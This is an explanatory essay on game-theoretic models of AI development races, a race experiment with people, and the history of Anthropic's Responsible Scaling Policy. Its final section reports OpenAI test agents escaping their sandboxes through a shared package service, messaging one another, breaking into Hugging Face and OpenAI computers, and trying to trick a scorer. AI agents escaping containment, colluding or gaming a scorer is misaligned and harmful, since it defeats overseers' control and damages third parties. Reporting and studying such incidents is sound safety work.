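In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team without this information has to choose one level of caution for every possibility, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a specific reason to be less cautious. The ranking of private and public information can change, and public information is safer when enmity is below 1 and capability matters little.

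Adding teams can also make disaster less likely. When e = 1, μ = 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), is more favourable to publishing capabilities. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who learn that they are close drastically reduce safety. On balance, public information was less dangerous than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. The race in the Armstrong model is maximally decisive because the highest score always wins.

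### Cheaper safety

Armstrong and colleagues fixed the price of total safety at one point of score, but the model easily accommodates other prices. If total safety costs k points, a team's score is c − ks. Dividing all the scores by k does not change the ranking, and it turns the model back into the original one with μ/k in place of μ. When no team knows any capability, the chance of disaster becomes

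1 − μ/(ken)

or zero once ken is no larger than μ. The number k is a safety tax. For the five hostile teams, halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and lowering it to 0.4 removes the danger altogether. Cheaper safety also helps when the teams have private or public information, because a larger μ lowers the risk in all three cases.

The formula contains only the product of k, e and n, so halving the safety tax has exactly the same effect as halving enmity or the number of teams. Technical progress can therefore make up for failed diplomacy, and vice versa. Once the product is small enough, every team adopts the safety method without any agreement. This is a numerical version of Carlsmith's point that a safety method has to be competitive only against actual rivals.

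### Risk compensation

The introduction to the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a scenario in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance and explain it to every relevant company and government. Several years later, companies still deploy systems that are just as dangerous as before.

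One possible reason is risk compensation, or taking more risk because each risky act has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the examples of seat belts and bicycle helmets. The extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit of such devices. Competition can increase the share that is lost, because companies will accept additional risk to beat their rivals.

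One change to the Armstrong model, not made in the original paper, produces this effect. In the original, an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose engineers find a way to lower that probability to h, so that an AI with safety level s causes a disaster with probability h(1 − s). Cutting safety by ε then adds only εh to the probability of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability and total safety sets a team back one point, the equilibrium probability of disaster is 1 − hμ/(en) while the teams still take some precautions, and h once they take none. The table shows the results for the five hostile teams with μ = 2.

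| Danger of an AI built without precautions (h) | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.15 | 68% |
| 71% | 0 | 71% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% |

At first, technical progress makes the world more dangerous, because the teams give up more safety than the engineers add. The trend reverses when h falls to about 71%, where the teams have no precautions left to give up. The engineers have to get h below 60% before the world is safer than it was at the start.

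Reducing the score a team gives up for safety and reducing the danger of an AI built without precautions thus have opposite effects on teams that are still taking precautions, and a real breakthrough may do both. With both changes in the model, the chance of disaster is 1 − hμ/(ken). The teams' behavior depends on the ratio k/h, which is the score a team gains for each unit of danger it adds. If a breakthrough reduces both the score given up for total safety and the danger of an AI without precautions by 20%, the ratio does not change. The five teams lower their safety level from 0.4 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%, as in GovAI's puzzle.

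In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found risk compensation in a more detailed model of two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge starts at level 1 or 2 and has a fixed chance of rising each period until it reaches level 3, where the technology is completely safe. Each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. From level 2 upwards, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e.

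Their main example has enmity of 0.3 and starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. The leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed. The researchers then vary the danger of the most powerful version and find that the states' behaviour changes when this danger crosses about 17% and again at about 20%. The overall risks in the table come from solving the game with their settings and using the safest equilibrium where there are several.

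| Danger of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. | 17% |
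| 6% | The same | 6% |

Reducing the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16% roughly quadruples the overall danger, because at 22% both states were too afraid of the technology to use it. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety improvements are certain to reduce the overall risk only when the technology is already so safe that both states deploy it fully at every stage. Hostile states reach that point at a lower level of safety because they are willing to deploy dangerous systems. Making those systems safer is therefore mostly a gain, whereas friendlier states may be holding back because of the danger. Lower enmity is still better because it never raises the overall risk in this model.

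These results complicate Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is "unambiguously good". Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work on powerful weapons until it can substantially reduce the danger. This advice would be hard to follow, because researchers would have to know how close each state is to deploying such a weapon.

Modeling Cooperation is more doubtful that a safety improvement would raise the total risk. In its related model, this can happen only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, which the group calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It expects a partial loss of the benefit to be more common. It agrees with Stafford and colleagues that safety improvements help most when developers are already as reckless as they can be, because they can't gain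 any more performance by taking extra risk.

The effect of better safeguards depends in practice on whether developers are holding back systems because they are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Better safeguards would be a good reason to release such a model more widely, but wider release would offset some of the added safety. This may still be worth it, since people also get the benefits of the model. The race models include only the danger and who wins, so they are little help in judging whether the extra use is worth the risk.

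### Laggards and the number of competitors

Stafford and colleagues found that whether a small lead is as dangerous as Bostrom feared depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. But a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning will deploy technology it barely understands. Catching up makes that laggard less dangerous, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

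They compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and runners who are level have a chance of winning honestly. The runner most tempted to cheat is close enough to win by cheating but too far behind to win otherwise. The leader may then also deploy early, to end the race before the runner behind causes a disaster.

Chip export controls could therefore have opposite effects at different stages. They would make a race safer if they left a rival with no hope of winning, but a rival that was behind, hostile and still capable might respond by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps. They think reducing enmity, or giving both sides reasons not to deploy, may be more effective.

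In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the number of competitors matters for a different reason than in the Armstrong model. Each firm in the paper's model divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

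When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The researchers think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies call for stricter regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds all the firms would free each one from having to match the others.

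In their model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. Below the critical number of firms, however, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra money on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore be counterproductive when there are few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, partly because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the size of such racing effects.

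### Rivals who can watch and respond

Teams in the Armstrong model choose once and cannot react to one another, whereas real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such firms do not stop.

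The model has two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Each step forward raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. It also raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit that neither will pass. A firm that stops at the limit knows its rival will notice and want to stop as well.

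The limit is not necessarily safe. The firms may continue as long as the next step would increase a firm's profits by a larger proportion than the disaster rate. In one of the paper's examples, with its standard settings, they reach the limit when the disaster rate is 0.8 per unit of time. If the rate starts at 0.4 and both firms go to the limit, the total chance of disaster is 63%. If engineers halve the rate at every level of technology, the firms go twice as far before stopping, and the chance rises to 78%. This risk compensation is so strong because the danger grows exponentially with the technology and the firms always stop at the same disaster rate, however safe they were at the start.

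Firms may not stop at all if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, so both may prefer to race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, this temptation can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

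Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and start again while safety research catches up. Firms can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, and the level of technology that is safe rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays at or below that level. The paper calls this pacing, and contrasts it with racing at full speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β the smaller rate at which it lowers its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

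- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, firms give up less growth by pacing. The cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing at a much lower level of danger. Technical progress can therefore help the governance problem directly, even if firms' attitudes toward each other don't change. But progress that only makes racing less dangerous lowers the effective hazard, which can then fall back below the cutoff.

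Governance could achieve the most with the least force in the middle range. Both firms would generally prefer pacing there, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, they need assurance about each other more than punishment. Secrecy makes that assurance harder to get. If a firm can hide its internal progress for time L, it can gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5 and six months of secrecy, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the period of secrecy.

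This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But in their model, firms learn their rivals' capability before making a single, final choice, so each can work out how much safety it needs to give up. In a long race, a firm that sees how a rival behaves can reward restraint and respond to cheating.

Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cares about a disaster only for the profits the firm would lose. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier. But the firms in the model know exactly how dangerous each step is. If real companies disagree about the danger, one may think the danger is in the range where pacing makes sense while its rival sees no reason to slow down.

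### An experiment with people

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an online game in which pairs of participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The participant who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied participants shared the prize.

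Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner or tied participant could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen unsafe development. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk.

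The game developed from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn more. When the race is short and unsafe development is v times as fast as safe development, the model has three risk zones. If the risk is below 1 − 1/v, the players do best when everyone is unsafe. If it is above 1 − 1/(3v), they become safe without regulation. In between, they would all be better off safe, but they end up unsafe. Regulating unsafe behaviour improves welfare only in the middle zone. With v = 1.5, as in the experiment, the middle zone runs from 33% to 78%, so the experiment's three risk levels fall into different zones.

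Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group later to test a prediction that differences would be larger at low risk.

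The payoffs may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two participants who always choose the safe move earn 59 units each. If one makes a single unsafe move, that participant finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move in nine brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so the participant can expect about 99 units. A little corner-cutting was therefore very profitable at every risk level, as long as the other participant did not respond.

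After their main hypotheses had failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses of 338 participants. The clearest finding was that people tended to copy unsafe behaviour. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

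The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, a larger lead went with slightly higher estimated odds of an unsafe choice. The researchers also warn that these are associations rather than causal effects, because each move depends on both players' earlier moves. The results fit the idea that competitors respond to each other's recklessness, but someone would need to repeat the experiment with these hypotheses registered in advance.

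Asking AI systems to play the companies would not be a good substitute for more human data. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same kind of race and found that they used more extreme strategies than people did.

The experiment also leaves out the main reason for worrying about AI races, which is that an AI disaster could harm rivals and bystanders. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk. People might take more risks if others bore part of the harm. They might also be more willing to hold back together if one reckless player could ruin everyone, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models when the danger is high enough. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize for winning, so the experiment does not show how much more safely people would have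 acted without competition.

Unlike anonymous pairs of people online, companies and states also have boards, regulators, voters and reputations, can negotiate, and face many rivals over several years. Some of these differences would encourage caution and others would add pressure. A company can promise publicly to stop if its systems become too dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a promise makes rivals slow down too, but only if they believe it.

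## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never had to pause. It explained that it could not measure its models' dangers well enough to persuade others to act, and that it saw little use in stopping alone.

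### Thresholds and safeguards

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in helping people build biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. Under a clause quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic would stop scaling up, or delay new models, whenever it could build systems faster than it could meet the required safety procedures. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was promising to keep its capability frontier inside its safety range.

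Anthropic (2026) listed four things it had hoped the policy would do. Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Other companies would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to press rivals and governments to act too. By the time the necessary safeguards were too hard for one company, governments would see the danger and help. The pledge to solve a control problem on schedule therefore depended on others making progress on the governance problem.

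The policy always had an exception for competition, which later became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces the exception to a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

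Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity, he defends such exceptions and recalls that METR recommended them from the beginning, so that careful developers would not slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He expected the policies to work mainly because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of being caught without it.

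### The third level, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The central safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal.

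Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners selling the models used the same filters. Busy people did this because it was a public goal that the leadership supported. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth so much effort, and he worries that the focus on weight theft took attention away from ordinary security. He is defending his own work, but his doubts make his account of the benefits more believable.

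Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where the earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. The argument is reasonable, but Mowshowitz complains more generally that requirements changed when they were inconvenient.

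### Version 3.0: a company plan and an industry plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

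| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state attackers |
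| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue listed goals in security, monitoring, alignment testing and red-teaming | Make a strong argument that covers top states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

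Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering released models and some internal ones. In each report, it must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risk.

### Why the company gave up the pledge

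Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, and they interact.

One technical problem was that Anthropic's tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can pass such tests without being much help to a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The same difficulty arose with AI research. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the company decided two weeks before version 3.0 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required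 more subjective judgement than it would like.

This uncertainty weakened the case for collective rules because a company needs less evidence to restrain itself than to restrain others. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not show that the risk was low. A rival or legislature asked to accept the same burdens will want evidence that the risk is high, and Anthropic had no compelling evidence of that. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two standards the "grey zone", and expects developers to be in it for a long time. The original plan assumed that a model would cross a single line, early enough for harm to be prevented but late enough for the danger to alarm the world. In practice, a company that kept the pledge would have stopped near the start of the grey zone, when it had the least chance of persuading anyone else to stop.

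The size of the gap is a scientific question, but its importance depends on politics. If regulators treated AI as dangerous until its developers proved it safe, as they do with nuclear power, an inconclusive test would be a reason to stop. Karnofsky admits he overestimated how willing policymakers would be to take that approach.

Anthropic's political reason was that the climate had turned against regulation. It wrote that governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level. Some governments had begun to require published safety frameworks, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law that would require specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new in 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, whereas the company's announcement gives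 politics more weight.

The remaining reason, that one company could not achieve the highest safeguards by itself, is partly technical and partly political. Developers whose models reach the top thresholds might have to protect the weights from the most capable states. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against such states by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

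Better engineering could reduce this burden, and so could an agreement. Anthropic points out that developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to protect their model weights from one another. The security they need depends on the strongest attackers outside the regime, so each major power that joins makes the control problem easier for the rest.

The pledge also interfered with the measurements it relied on. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause, which would badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the calls got harder. Risk Reports remove it by letting the company describe a danger without automatically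 having to pause. But Williams and Freund note that a report of unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. The two strongest commitments concern "highly capable" models, which the company defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate.

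- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary to get one, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction. It will delay until it can.
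- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that worried Bostrom. Mowshowitz objects to a standard no higher than that of the least responsible major rival. In such a race, the appendix sets no standard, and only the company's own plan applies. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

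Williams and Freund observe that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if its rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker safeguards for future models and tightens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it then keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strict ones.

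AI companies also normally don't know how careful their rivals are. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He regards the appendix mostly as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms could sustain restraint when each quickly saw what the other was doing. The promise to match careful rivals fits that kind of cooperation, but Anthropic cannot act on it without some way to see what other companies are doing.

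### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company could pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

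The threshold for automated AI research proved especially hard to define. Anthropic now considers a model to have reached it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

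Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress. Under the July version, if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because the overall pace would be unchanged. It reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The company's two promises to delay apply only to models at about this threshold, so the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research before either promise took effect.

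There is some early evidence that a company will still work towards goals that have no threat behind them. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had succeeded on 6 October. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and when it set the goal it already had in mind a technical approach that it expected to work.

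### A broken promise or an honest admission

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but employees had described it as much firmer than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the company and many of its staff made the early commitments sound much firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

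Mowshowitz thinks the damage extends beyond one company, because developers and governments will find it harder to trust one another's commitments. This loss of trust is serious if a promise to stop slows rivals only when they believe it, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Williams and Freund add that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

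The other reading is that Anthropic admitted what is true of every AI company, that none can slow down alone without regulation. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this. Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they believe little was lost. Even Mowshowitz and Habryka agree that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later.

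Anthropic met the requirements of ASL-3, which it describes as a reasonable burden, and gave up the pledge when it expected a much heavier burden at the next levels. This timing does not quite fit the charge that the promise failed as soon as it became hard to keep. The pledge still failed as a commitment device, because people make binding promises for the occasions when keeping them will hurt.

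The two sides disagree most about whether restraint by one company could have changed the politics. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky thinks that, in the climate of early 2026, it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He argues that a company can propose a draw more persuasively while it leads the race than after it has dropped back. Critics reply that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, though its own leaders could have done more to create it. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it.

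No model ever triggered a pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have gone through with one, or whether its competitors would have followed or overtaken it. The lack of a pause does not show that the pledge had no effect, because the threat of having to stop may be part of why the company built its ASL-3 safeguards on time.

### The November 2026 statement and a voluntary delay

In November 2026, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day trading began. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned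 from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. Some safety researchers who have recently broken with the company argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan reports that the delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the field must slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test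 or threshold for reaching that conclusion.

The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding pledge, but it is weaker evidence that a company will do so at serious cost. The six-week delay was slightly shorter than the gap of about two months between the leading American developers in the spring. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm, although a single day's trading is a poor measure. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter.

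Amodei also proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems can help build their successors. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period on its own.

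## OpenAI's agent break-in and its two pauses, 2026

By the time Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI had paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times after failing to contain its own models. In July, AI agents (models that work through a task by running code and using software tools) escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. The July break-in happened even though OpenAI already had a safety framework and an incident response plan, and California had a law on frontier AI.

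### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct route to the internet. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for fetching software packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

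Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials they had found online and exploiting flaws in its software. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

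Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to noze's summary in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

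OpenAI also found that most of the agents already had the right answer. Some had read the test's public documentation, which describes a scorer that checks both whether an answer is right and how the agent got it. OpenAI's version did not check how, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways. The problem was made worse by the fact that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A few agents that found the board refused to join in, and one described the hacking in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical".

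### The warnings

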